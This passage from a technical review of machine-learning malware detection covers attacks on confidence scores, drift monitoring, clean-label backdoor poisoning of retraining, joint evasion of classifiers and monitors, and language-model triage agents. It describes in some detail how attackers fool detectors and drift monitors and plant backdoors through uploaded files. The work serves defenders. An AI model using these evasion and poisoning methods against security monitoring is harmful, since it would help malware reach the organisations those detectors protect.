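Proofpoint's software, which filters email for other organisations, exposed its scores to outsiders by writing them into message headers, the technical lines that email programs normally hide. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then at Silent Break Security, collected enough scores to train a copy of the filter's model, and studied the copy to learn what kinds of message received favourable scores. According to the public vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, which covers the product up to September 2019, an attacker could use such insights to deliver malicious email.

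In both cases, researchers demonstrated how to get malicious content accepted, not how to hide an alert. This work shows that outsiders can learn how a commercial detector's scores behave and then change them.

### How well the defences work

Adversarial training partly protects confidence scores from attack. In Emde and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, an attack that kept every verdict the same raised an ordinary network's ECE from 3.7% to 47.2%. After adversarial training, the most damaging attack of the same size raised ECE only from 9.0% to 13.5%, though the trained network was worse calibrated than the ordinary one when not under attack.

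Other results are less encouraging. Obadinma and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the expected calibration error under attack from 0.61 to 0.43, but also lowered accuracy by nine points. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection in their test. The studies used different models and attack strengths, so their results do not strictly contradict one another.

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 image models that other researchers had hardened. They explain part of the pattern by showing that hardened models tend to be under-confident, so an attacker has to push their scores further to make them over-confident. After over-confidence attacks, only a few of the 15 models trained on small images and half of the eight trained on ImageNet became over-confident. In a SOC,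 an under-confident detector would send more harmless events to analysts, so some of the protection would depend on analysts spending more time on reviews. The theory behind the result covers only two-class problems under ideal conditions.

Recalibrating scores after training does little against an attacker. Obadinma and colleagues tried temperature scaling, a common method that divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number, and the expected calibration error (ECE) under attack was 0.64. Their own method, which moves low confidence scores into a higher range, reduced it to 0.22. But it raises scores group by group, so it should leave a queue in much the same order, with the buried alert still near the bottom.

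Certified calibration limits how much any attack of a given size can change a model's results, whereas testing covers only known attacks. Emde and colleagues ran a model on many noisy copies of each image and combined the results. This method guarantees that small changes to an image cannot alter the verdict and can alter the confidence only within known bounds. They used these bounds to approximate the worst-case ECE, which was about 10% for the smallest changes they considered. The guarantees were much weaker for changes 20 times larger, with a worst-case ECE of 47% even with their best training method and a guaranteed correct verdict for only 35 to 38% of images.

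Hiding scores from outsiders would have blocked the method used against Proofpoint. It would also hinder attackers like the one assumed in *RAMP* (2026), a study of attacks on the data used to update Windows malware detectors. That attacker does not know how the detector works but can submit files and see their malware scores. Obadinma and colleagues' attacks without inside knowledge also relied on visible scores and needed an average of 74 queries per image to lower confidence.

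But hiding scores is not enough. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a model without inside knowledge, using only its verdicts, by working out the changes on substitute models and applying them to the target. This did less damage than an attack with full access. An attacker can also buy a copy of a commercial product and study it, as Cylance's case suggests. Hiding scores from analysts would remove information they use to decide what to check, so a sensible policy is to show scores inside the SOC but not in anything an outsider can read.

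A published success rate for any of these defences means little if the attackers in the test did not know about the defence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that tools for detecting manipulated inputs often seem effective against fixed attacks but fail once attackers know how the tools work.

### From images to files that must still run

Most of the evidence comes from images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and the picture still looks the same. With a program, however, changing one byte of code may stop it from working. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of test. In one, researchers change the numbers given to the model, much as they would with an image. In the other, they may change only the Windows program itself, and only in ways that keep it working. The first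 kind of test may use numbers that no working program could produce.

This restriction doesn't make programs safe. An image attack has to be small enough that a person won't notice it, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker can add a lot of unused material to it, as the Skylight researchers did. Such additions also undermine certified calibration, because its guarantees cover only small changes, and a large block of unused text is a large change to the file even though it doesn't affect what the program does.

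Confidence scores can be just as fragile on data other than images. In 2020 Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four models designed to estimate their own uncertainty, using images and tables of numbers. On one table, small changes to the inputs reduced a measure of how well one model's certainty identified correct predictions from 99.7 to 8.3 out of 100. Part of the fall occurred because the attack also made many more predictions wrong. The researchers could alter the numbers freely, so the result does not show whether the same would happen with programs.

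Security researchers have begun to measure directly how attacks change confidence scores. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) alters Linux programs while preserving what they do. It counts an attack as having an effect if it lowers the detector's confidence that the file is malware, even when the verdict does not change, and it measures the average drop. A lower score can move an alert down the queue, but how far depends on the scores of the other alerts that day.

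An attacker may not need any of these techniques against a detector that has drifted. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, where nobody had tampered with the scores, at least 69% of each month's errors on average fell outside the 400 most uncertain apps.

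## Drift monitoring, retraining and attacks on both

A SOC that checks its detector only against labels learns of a decline weeks after it began. A drift monitor can give earlier warning by measuring how far new files, or their scores, have moved away from the training data. The SOC can then refuse to act on doubtful verdicts, pay people to label doubtful files, or retrain the detector. Attackers can interfere with the monitor and with each of these responses.

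### Comparing batches of scores

The simplest monitors compare the scores that a detector gives this month with the scores it gave in a reference period. They need no labels. Suppose the scores are distributed like this:

| Malware score | Reference period | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 80% of files | 70% of files |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| Above 0.8 | 10% | 10% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

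KS = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|

F(s) is the share of files that score s or less. In the example, the two shares differ most at a score of 0.2, where they are 70% and 80%, so KS is 0.10.

The population stability index (PSI) adds up the changes in every band. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, give it as

PSI = Σ (c_b − r_b) × ln(c_b / r_b)

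where r_b is the share of files in band b in the reference period and c_b is the share now. The top band has not changed and adds nothing, so

PSI = (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70 / 0.80) + (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.0134 + 0.0693 = 0.083.

Under a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates a negligible shift and one above 0.25 a large shift. The shift here counts as negligible, even though the detector is now unsure about twice as many files.

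Neither statistic measures accuracy. A new version of a popular program can shift thousands of scores without causing one wrong verdict. The password-stealing program in the earlier example, which the detector scored at 5%, would fall in the lowest band with the harmless files without noticeably changing either statistic.

Rare attacks also barely change the KS statistic, which cannot move by more than the share of files that changed. If 50 files out of 100,000 belong to a new campaign, they can shift it by at most 0.0005. Batch comparisons are therefore better at detecting a change in ordinary software or a mass outbreak than a targeted attack.

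### Judging one file at a time

Other monitors give each file its own score for unfamiliarity. CADE, mentioned earlier as a rival to Guldemir and colleagues' model, trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the features from that list. The training also pushes the lists for malicious and benign files apart. The centre of each class is the average of its lists.

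To judge a new file, CADE measures its distance d from the centre of a class and compares it with m, the median distance for that class's training files. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, write the result as

anomaly = |d − m| / (b × m)

where b is a constant. (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, describe CADE's yardstick slightly differently, as the median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a training file's distance and m.) Take b as 1.5. A file that lies 8 units from the malware centre, where 2 is typical, has an anomaly score of 6 / 3 = 2 for malware. If it lies 5 units from the benign centre, where 4 is typical, its score for benign files is 1 / 6 = 0.17. CADE keeps the lower of the two, because a file that fits either class is not unfamiliar.

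Transcendent rests on conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that judges a new case by ranking it among old ones. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, first choose a measure of how badly a file fits a class. For a classifier with a dividing line, this can be how close the file lies to the line. The p-value for a class is then

p = (known files of that class that fit it no better than the new file) / (all known files of that class).

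Suppose the detector calls a file malicious. Of 100 known malicious files, 32 fit their class no better than this one does, so its p-value for malware is 0.32. Of 100 known benign files, 8 fit the benign class no better, so its p-value for benign is 0.08. Two numbers follow from these:

- Credibility is the p-value of the class that the detector chose, here 0.32. A low value means that the file looks unlike the examples behind the verdict.
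- Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes, here 0.92. A low value means that the file would also fit another class.

This confidence is unrelated to the detector's own confidence score. High confidence with low credibility is the typical sign of drift, because a file with both is not much like anything in the training data.

The original version of the method, Transcend, retrained the classifier once for every training file. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data, and cut it to between 11.5 and 46 hours by holding files out in batches. They also found that Transcend's original test was too easy because it imitated drift by joining two separate collections of apps. The features of its training and test malware differed more than three times as much as they did under natural drift.

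### Refusing a verdict

To determine which files a detector should reject, Barbero and colleagues search for one credibility threshold per class. They aim for the best F1 on the files the detector still classifies, while limiting how many it may reject. Without that limit, a detector could get an excellent F1 by classifying only a few easy files. Rejected files go into quarantine, then to slower automated analysis or to a person.

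In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) show that rejecting uncertain cases can improve a classifier's results on the rest. They trained a neural network on Android apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from the next two years. Without rejection, its area under time (AUT) for F1 was 0.61. Rejecting the 400 apps with the least certain predictions each month, roughly 9% of the total, raised the AUT on the others to 0.75. Ordinary classifiers gained less, with the best of them rising from 0.64 to 0.69.

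The 0.75 figure excludes the hardest apps, which somebody still has to judge. It also depends on uncertainty predicting errors well, which it often did not do in Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro's tests.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning puts the same reviews to a second use. Analysts label the most doubtful files, and engineers add them to the training data. McFadden and colleagues' network, without any rejection, improved like this:

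| Labels a month | AUT for F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.77 |

The first 50 labels produced two thirds of the total gain. A common estimate is that one company can review 80 files a day, so labelling even 400 a month would take about a week, if a quick verdict on each file is enough.

This takes far fewer labels than labelling everything. On the older collection of apps, from 2014 to 2018, the best ordinary classifier in McFadden and colleagues' comparison reached an AUT of 0.82 with 400 labels a month, or 19,200 over four years. Kan and colleagues' neural network, retrained on every app, needed about ten times as many labels to reach the same score on a collection of the same size from the same period.

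Once the labels arrive, teams can update the model in two ways. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* calls them cold-start retraining, which discards the old model and trains a new one on all the data, and warm-start fine-tuning, which continues training the old model on the new labels. Teams also have to decide when to retrain. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested a schedule meant to avoid needless updates by retraining only when a monitor signals drift.

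If engineers fix a detector's list of features at the start, retraining it on new labels cannot teach it about features outside that list. Many Android detectors use only the 10,000 features that were most informative in the first year. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, counted the distinct features, such as permissions, web addresses and function names, in a collection of apps and found that 85% of those in the test period had never occurred in the training year.

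### Learning from the detector's own verdicts

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction that engineers treat as a true label. Pseudo-labels require no manual labelling and are available immediately, but training on them risks self-poisoning, in which the model learns from its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them.

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reduces the danger by setting a different confidence threshold for each class. In its main Android tests, the model had to be at least 96% to 98% confident, depending on the type of model, to label an app benign for its own training, but only 63% to 70% confident to label one malicious. Malware drifts more than legitimate software, so a strict threshold for malware would exclude the new samples the model most needs. A low-confidence "malicious" label is also still fairly informative, because developers of legitimate apps have no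 reason to imitate malware, whereas an app labelled "benign" with low confidence may be disguised malware.

The thresholds also move each month:

new threshold = λ × (average score of the files given that verdict) + (1 − λ) × base threshold

λ sets how quickly they follow the data. ADAPT then makes altered copies of the files, keeps only the copies on which the model's verdict does not change, and trains on blends of two files with blended labels, which makes the model less over-confident.

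The table gives the average monthly F1 of one type of model, an ensemble of decision trees. The last column gives the scores for retraining with the true label of every file.

| Test data | No updates | Pseudo-labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows files, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
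| Windows files, 2020 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

On Android, where drift is severe, pseudo-labels gave between a third and a half of the improvement that true labels would have given, but on the Windows files there was little to recover. On the longer Android test, the share of benign apps that the model flagged also rose from 1.0% to 2.3%, an increase a SOC would notice. Wrong pseudo-labels accumulated too, especially after the fourth year.

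Without such precautions the method can fail badly. Alam and colleagues used an adaptive random forest, the same self-updating type of model as in Ceschin and colleagues' experiment, and updated it with its own predictions for the 2018 Windows files. It ended up flagging 92% of the benign files as malicious.

A few human labels seem to help far more than any number of pseudo-labels. With 50 human labels a month on the most uncertain apps, F1 on the 2020–21 Android data was 0.813, and adding pseudo-labels raised it only to 0.817. The 0.813 is doubtful. The same type of model reached only 0.683 with every true label, so the two experiments must differ in more than their labels. The test months held only about 46 malicious apps each, and the way the scoring treated the 50 reviewed apps could greatly affect the result.

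*SEED*, by Amalapuram and colleagues, trains a network with few labels by pairing files. For each unlabelled file, it looks for a labelled one with a similar internal representation and trains the network to give both the same verdict. The later months start with no labels, and an analyst supplies a limited number. With labels for 20% of the Windows files in the first five months, SEED reached an AUT of 0.810 on malware from the next seven. An earlier method reached 0.613 with the same 20% and 0.795 with all the labels. On Android, SEED reached 0.855, while the earlier method reached 0.780 with 20% of the labels and 0.879 with all of them. These AUTs summarise precision and recall over all thresholds, so they are not comparable with the F1 figures. A much simpler method with full labels reached 0.938 on the Android data, so labels still matter a lot.

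The SEED tests also cast doubt on the common practice of using the labelling budget on the files farthest from anything known. When analysts labelled these files, most turned out to be benign, and the classifier became biased and performed worse. Labelling the files closest to the known groups worked better.

### Learning when to refuse

DRMD trains its network to answer "benign", "malicious" or "refuse". The network learns by reinforcement, gaining points for good decisions and losing them for bad ones. Verdicts on malware count about ten times as much as verdicts on benign apps. A refusal gains points if the verdict it replaced would have been wrong and loses points if that verdict would have been right.

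On the 2021–23 apps, the network refused an average of 53 apps a month, and retraining on those apps gave an AUT of 0.72. Simply refusing and labelling the 50 most uncertain apps gave a slightly higher AUT of 0.74 with the same kind of network. The workload was also hard to control. A higher penalty for refusing cut refusals to about five a month but lowered the AUT to 0.61. With a smaller set of features, the network refused between 600 and 950 apps a month.

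McFadden and colleagues combined rejection with active learning and report an average gain of 10 points over the best ordinary classifier, but the gain varied by about 11 points across settings. Many of the biggest gains came from the smaller feature set, on which the best ordinary classifier sometimes scored as low as 0.11. On the older apps, with the usual features and 400 labels a month, the learned policy scored 7 to 11 points below an ordinary classifier.

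### Getting past the classifier and the monitor together

A malicious file that fools the classifier can still be caught if the drift monitor sends it to an analyst. Yang and colleagues tested attacks on the classifier and monitor together. Their defender trains a neural network classifier and a monitor, either CADE or Transcendent, on older files. An analyst then examines the 500 files from a later month that the monitor ranks as most drifted, and catches any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file benign and the monitor doesn't rank it in the top 500. Reviewing 500 files is generous, since that is 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of its Android apps.

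The attacker cannot see the defender's models but knows 10% of the files in the training data. He uses these files to build a surrogate, a model he can study freely that imitates either the classifier or CADE's autoencoder. He then finds a single change that he can apply to any malicious file. The change may only raise feature values, because adding material to a program is much less likely to break it than removing material. On Windows, he can alter only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the file. On Android, he can add between 50 and 500 features.

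The change worked against the classifier alone for 78% of malicious Windows files at the smallest size tested and 100% at the two largest. It worked for 72% of Android malware with 50 added features and 99% with 500. The researchers altered malware from the classifier's own training data, which it had already learned to recognise. They report similar results for later malware.

CADE made the attacker's task harder. Bigger changes fooled the classifier more often, but past a certain size the attack as a whole succeeded less often. Large values produce patterns that occur nowhere in the training data, so the autoencoder places those files far from the benign centre, where the monitor flags them. On Android, success fell when the attacker added 100 features instead of 50, then rose again when he had a longer list of features to choose from. Changes designed on a surrogate of the autoencoder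 worked better than those designed on a surrogate of the classifier, which ignored the distance to the benign centre.

Transcendent reacted differently because it measures the distance from the dividing line between the classes. A file pushed far to the benign side of that line looks like a typical benign file, even if it resembles none. Larger changes designed on the surrogate classifier therefore did better against Transcendent than against CADE. Attacks succeeded far more often when Transcendent used the classifier's internal representation than when it used a separate autoencoder, because a monitor that relies on the classifier's representation tends to share the classifier's mistakes.

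Yang and colleagues changed feature values within plausible limits but did not build working programs. They also assumed the same fixed analyst budget for every attack. An attacker might do better by flooding the review list with odd but harmless files, as he could flood an alert queue, but they did not test this.

### Keeping the scores still

Acharya and Zhang studied monitors that compare batches of scores. They trained a neural network to classify Windows files as malicious or benign, reaching over 95% accuracy, and gave the attacker full access to it. The attacker alters the numbers that describe each malicious file, up to a fixed limit per feature, so that the network classifies the file as benign. Some versions of the attack also penalize moving the numbers too far from those of the original malware. The researchers then compared the malware's scores before and after the attack.

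| Penalty | Largest change per feature | Malware scored benign | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 3.1% | 0.0025 |
| On distance from the original | 0.0005 | 3.1% | 0.0008 |
| On distance from the original | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.090 |
| On change in the features' proportions | 0.05 | 17.7% | 0.245 |
| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| On difference between batches | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.333 |

At the setting with the least drift, the attack stays hidden but hardly works. About 3% of the malware passed, and the network may have missed some or all of that 3% before the change, since the success rate counts every malicious file scored as benign afterward. The attacks that worked on most of the malware all pushed the PSI well above 0.25. An attacker could keep the PSI just under 0.25 and get about 18% of the malware through.

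This is encouraging for defenders, but the test favours the monitor. It compares malware only with malware, and a SOC does not know in advance which files are malicious. Suppose 1% of all files are malware, every one of them scores above 0.8, and the benign files all score lower. If an attacker alters all the malware and 72% of it drops into the lower range, the top band shrinks from 1% of files to 0.28%, and

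PSI = (0.0028 − 0.01) × ln(0.0028 / 0.01) + (0.9972 − 0.99) × ln(0.9972 / 0.99) ≈ 0.009.

A monitor tracking all the scores would register that as negligible, although nearly three quarters of the malware now gets past the detector. However, few real attackers have full access to a detector, and nobody has shown that programs would still work after these changes.

### Poisoning the update

Retraining gives an attacker a way to change the model. When a detector retrains on pseudo-labels, the attacker needs no access to the training data. They only have to send files that the detector wrongly classifies as benign with high confidence, and the next update will train it to classify such files as safe. Alam and colleagues leave defence against this kind of targeted poisoning to future work.

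Malware can also enter training data through public uploads. *Trident* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that malware authors often submit early versions to scanners such as VirusTotal and keep changing the code until no product detects it. Defenders collect training files from the same services, so the undetected version can enter a training set as benign.

An attacker can poison retraining even when the labels are accurate. In Yang and colleagues' attack, the attacker adds a change to harmless programs, uploads them, and later makes the same change to his malware. Because the harmless programs are correctly labelled benign, the retrained classifier learns to associate the change with benign files and lets the malware through. Researchers call this a clean-label backdoor. The retrained model still performs well on ordinary files, so a routine test before deployment would not reveal the backdoor.

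The table compares the attack with and without poisoning, against the classifier alone. The researchers inserted 1,000 poisoned Windows files (roughly 3% of the retraining data) or 4,000 poisoned Android apps (roughly 5%).

| Change added to the malware | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, size 0.25 | 78% | 86% |
| Windows, size 0.5 | 98% | nearly 100% |
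| Windows, size 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72% | 88% |
| Android, 500 features | 99% | nearly 100% |

Poisoning helps an attacker most when they can make only small changes, because large changes succeed without it. In the experiment, every file added at retraining was poisoned, which is more than an attacker could manage when thousands of ordinary files arrive in the same month.

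Adding more poisoned files can make them easier for a monitor to detect. An autoencoder has to rebuild each file from its short list of numbers, so it must keep different files apart. As poisoned files accumulate near the benign centre, an autoencoder without enough capacity to separate them there moves files with the attacker's change further out. With a small autoencoder on Windows, the average distance of such files from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. A larger autoencoder had spare capacity and showed no such increase on the Windows files, so a defender cannot rely on this effect.

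Several checks limit the damage. One is to keep the original, trusted training data in every update, as ADAPT does, so that new files cannot displace what the model learned from reliable labels. ADAPT's strict threshold for benign verdicts also blocks many disguised files, but not those built to score as confidently benign. Capping the share of new training files from any one source would make flooding harder, though an attacker can open many accounts.

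Waiting helps when a file's first label is wrong. SEED can hold new files back for one, three or eleven months before it stores them for repeated training, because antivirus verdicts often settle in that time. The delay slows the detector's adaptation to new threats, and it doesn't protect against a clean-label backdoor, because the poisoned files are correctly labelled from the start.

An attacker's easiest move is to pad a malicious file with harmless code, and a monotonic model can prevent this because added code cannot lower the file's score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro built MalSets, a monotonic detector for Android, and gave it 400 new labels a month. In one test, they altered every malicious app from January 2022 on, so the altered apps also entered the pool for retraining. MalSets kept the highest F1 of the detectors under attack. None of five attacks evaded it, even with up to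 100 pieces of harmless code added to each app and full knowledge of the model. Unlike earlier monotonic detectors, it lost little accuracy when not under attack. However, the attackers in these tests could only add code, while real malware authors also remove and disguise it.

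## Language-model detectors and triage agents

The points-based classifier described earlier missed a new password stealer. A language model may recognise one without any labelled example, because its training text includes descriptions of password theft. This is the main reason to hope language models can escape the reactive cycle.

Language-model detectors and triage agents still depend on past attacks. A model's training text ends at a cutoff date, and much of what it contains about attacks comes from reports that analysts wrote after investigating them. A triage agent starts only after another detector raises an alert. Engineers can also give a model new reports. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that reads the text and images of reports on cloud attacks and drafts detection rules, with 92% precision and 98% recall. This makes it faster to turn a report into a rule,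 but someone still has to discover the attack and write the report.

### Detection without retraining

*Moirae* (2026) tests language-model agents that judge Android apps by how they behave when run, with no training on labelled apps. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. Over the same years, the accuracy of one conventional classifier, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. But the agents' recall was only about 77% in 2021, partly because some malware stays inactive unless certain conditions are met. The comparison also favours the agents, since few vendors would go five years without updating a classifier, and the language model's training text may include descriptions of malware from those years.

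A detector that ages well can still miss malware from a new source. The language-model detector in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) held its detection rate for nine months without retraining. On malware from a different collection, it still ranked a malicious file above a benign one about 95% of the time, and a comparison detector ranked the files just as well. But the decision thresholds set on the first collection let about half of the new malware through. As with the ageing Android models, someone has to reset the threshold using labelled files from the new source.

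General knowledge also helps less when the input carries little meaning. Some malware finds its operators by generating long lists of random-looking domain names. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to detect such names. On names in date order, the model flagged about 20% of the harmless ones and missed about 19% of the malicious ones.

### Trident: rules written by a language model

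*Trident* makes a stronger case because it compares a language-model system with a classifier that was kept up to date. The comparison used Windows files from 2019 and 2020, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the sandbox report on each file.

Used alone, the model caught 96.2% of malware but flagged 8.8% of benign files. At that rate, a million benign files would produce 88,000 false alarms. For example, the model treated a harmless program's change to the computer's internet proxy settings as suspicious.

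The researchers therefore had the model turn what it flagged as suspicious into rules that they could test. It produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious files in the first month of data. The researchers discarded rules that failed to run properly or that matched any of 7,006 benign files from the same month, which left 8,648. They then grouped rules with similar names so that several versions of the same rule would count only once. A file that matches more than six groups is classed as malicious, and one that matches none is classed as benign. The language model classifies files that match one to six groups.

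The full system takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model and a conventional classifier made up of decision trees that use features of the file itself. The table gives averages over the following year.

| Detector | Malware caught | Benign files flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Decision trees, updated monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
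| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 |
| Rules, with the language model for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Trident (all three voting) | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

For eight months of the year the decision trees were one or two points of F1 ahead of the rules, but then their F1 dropped to about 0.91 while the rules' F1 stayed fairly steady. The trees had more trouble with malware families missing from their training data. In November 2019 they missed 47% of the files from such families and the rules missed 8%, although the two were almost level by the following March. The trees also began to miss about 15% of the files from families they had trained on.

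One file that the decision trees missed came from fynloski, a family that first appeared four months after training. The trees gave it a malware score of 0.36. Several rules caught it because it hid files and kept itself running in the same ways as three older families. The rules failed mostly on files whose sandbox reports were nearly empty because the program had crashed or had detected the sandbox and done nothing. The trees could still judge those files, so the rules and trees together did better than either alone.

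Trident's recall was only 0.6 points higher than that of the updated trees, which the researchers retrained each month with labels for only a random 1% of the previous month's files. A vendor that retrains weekly on far more labels might do better. The result is still useful to an organisation that cannot label files regularly, because Trident needed no new labels after the first month. However, it did need that month's 11,313 labelled files, and each file must be run in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more.

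Gemini may already have read about these old files during training. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers collected malware first seen in 2026, more than a year after the model's training text ends. They had a closely related Gemini model write rules from 4,307 of these samples and tested the rules on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% on the older data, so memorised descriptions probably don't explain the main result. But the 589 files came from the same collection as the 4,307, so the check did not measure how well rules written in 2026 will work on later malware. It also included no new benign files.

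### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

A language model can sound certain when it is wrong, so some researchers run several copies and measure how much they disagree. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) describes MAGMA, a malware detector that does this. It translates a program's code into a readable form, finds similar functions in a library of labelled files, and shows them to five copies of the same model. Each copy votes "malicious" or "benign", and the votes can differ because the copies generate their answers with some randomness.

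If p is the share of votes for "malicious", the conflict score is

conflict = −[p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)]

The conflict score is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split. MAGMA passes a file to a person when the score reaches 0.80, so with five copies it passes on only three-to-two splits. At that setting it sent people 4.2% of files and missed 1.6% of malware. Lowering the limit to 0.60, which adds the four-to-one splits, cut the misses to 0.5% but sent people 14.8% of files. The score averaged above 0.8 for wrong verdicts and below 0.15 for correct ones, so most of the errors occurred where the copies disagreed.

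MAGMA's accuracy came mostly from its library of labelled functions. Without the labelled examples, the language model reached an F1 of 79.6%. A simple vote among the most similar labelled functions, with no language model, reached 95.8%, and the full system reached 98.4%. The language model improved the detector, but the detector still depended on labelled incidents.

Comparing the answers of several copies of a model cannot expose a mistake that they all make. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often two conventional models made errors on the same events when rating the severity of network events. Both were wrong on 13.4% of events, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. Of all the system's errors, 57% occurred when the models agreed. When the researchers made one model more accurate, the two disagreed less often,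 and the share of errors on which they agreed rose slightly. The study used no language models, but copies of a single language model share all their training, which is even more reason to expect them to fail together.

### ALERT-BENCH: investigating one alert at a time

Triage agents can avoid some of these problems because they can look for more evidence before they decide. But language models struggle without an alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents raw Windows logs and had them search for the malicious events with no hint of where to look. Leading models failed badly, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security*.

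Tsegai and colleagues measured how well agents perform when given an alert. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a working SIEM. The agent receives one alert, can search the surrounding records, and must then dismiss or escalate the alert. The main test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack.

The researchers compared five common designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

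- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct chooses each search after seeing the result of the last one.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine reviews its own verdict and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and then decides again.

Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest design, did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2%.

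The investigation records show that agents often searched for related activity and found nothing, perhaps because they had searched for the wrong address or period, and then treated the empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless. This explains part of the failure. The table shows how often three of the designs dismissed real attacks.

| Design | Attacks dismissed when every search came back empty | Attacks dismissed when a search found something |
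|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

Across all five designs, dismissing alerts when an investigation found no records was right 82% of the time, with 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. This accuracy makes the habit look sensible, but it is high simply because most alerts are harmless. The other 391 of the 602 missed attacks occurred in investigations that did find records, so empty searches don't explain all the misses.

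Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, mostly by dismissing attacks it had already caught. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding any new records, so it was only reinterpreting the same evidence. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may never be looked at again.

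### AIDA: stronger evidence before dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues built a triage system, AIDA, to address these failures. It divides the work among three language-model agents and a plain program that runs the searches. The Strategist gathers evidence and gives a verdict, citing the records that support it. The Adversary checks the evidence for contradictions and gaps without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. The Judge then decides or requests another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it. An empty search counts as a gap in the evidence unless it helps establish a harmless explanation.

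On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. Almost all of the extra work was justified, because 18.0% of the alerts were real attacks and only about 12 of the 230 that AIDA escalated were harmless. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds to process.

The gain in recall seems to come from how the Strategist gathers and records evidence, and the debate between agents was probably not the main reason for the improvement. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, 92.6%. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing an alert that the Strategist would have escalated. This reduced false alarms but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. The researchers also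 adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, which may have given it an advantage over the five general designs.

That attack was a narrow test. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a website for hidden pages and weak spots, and two detection rules for web-server errors raised all 220. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms in the sample, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have chosen that filter without the labels, but its success shows how uniform the attacks were. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two for privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains greater control of a machine. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, but an attack at that stage matters more than a scan, which an analyst might reasonably close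 if it found nothing.

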